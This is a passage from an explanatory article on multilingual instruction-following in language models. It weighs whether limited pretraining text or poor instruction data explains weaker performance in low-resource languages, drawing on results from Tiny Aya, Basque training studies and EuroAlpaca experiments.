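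Tiny Aya translated better than Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages. In Sant and colleagues' experiment, it also followed instructions better than the other three models before any extra training, scoring 42.1% against 30.5% for the next best. The combined changes may well be the reason, but the comparison can't show which changes mattered, and the models differ in many other ways.

The regional versions of Tiny Aya come closer to a controlled test. The developers gave them the same pretraining, trained them on different mixtures of instruction data, and then merged them with the global version. Specialising raised translation scores on ChrF, a measure of overlapping characters, by up to 5.5 points in South Asian languages and by an average of 1.7 points in African ones. Changes after pretraining can therefore help some languages, at least in translation.

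*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found Tiny Aya much less balanced. On its test of linguistic ability, the model strongly favoured the best-resourced languages and did worse than other models of up to 9 billion parameters in low- and mid-resource ones. But the test includes languages that aren't among Tiny Aya's 70, such as Abkhaz and Apurinã, an indigenous language of Brazil, so the model could be fairly even across the languages its developers chose and still be weak in those they left out.

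### Weighing the two explanations

The Basque studies support the explanation that models follow instructions less well in some languages because they were trained on too little text in them. Training on more Basque text produced large improvements, and training on English instructions worked almost as well as training on Basque ones. A lack of Basque instructions is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a model trained on little Basque text.

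Sant and colleagues' results favour the other explanation, because the models' scores moved by 13 points while their pretraining stayed fixed. But most of that movement was damage from faulty examples and the repair of that damage. It would explain the gap in a commercial model only if the developer had trained on similarly faulty translations, which the experiment doesn't test.

The causes may also depend on each other, since good instruction data may help most when a model already knows the language fairly well. Tiny Aya, whose developers worked hardest to balance its pretraining, gained 8 points from EuroAlpaca, while the other three models gained between 0.6 and 4.4. Likewise, the Basque preference pairs helped only the model trained on extra Basque text.

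No experiment described here varies both the plain text and the quality of the instructions and counts how many constraints the model meets. Sainz and colleagues varied the text but measured benchmark scores and preferences, while Sant and colleagues counted constraints but did not vary the text. Many of the low-resource languages in EuroAlpaca also have close relatives with plenty of text, such as Italian for Venetian and Norwegian Bokmål for Nynorsk. Training on Italian text may help a model use good Venetian instructions, but no related language gives it comparable help with Quechua.
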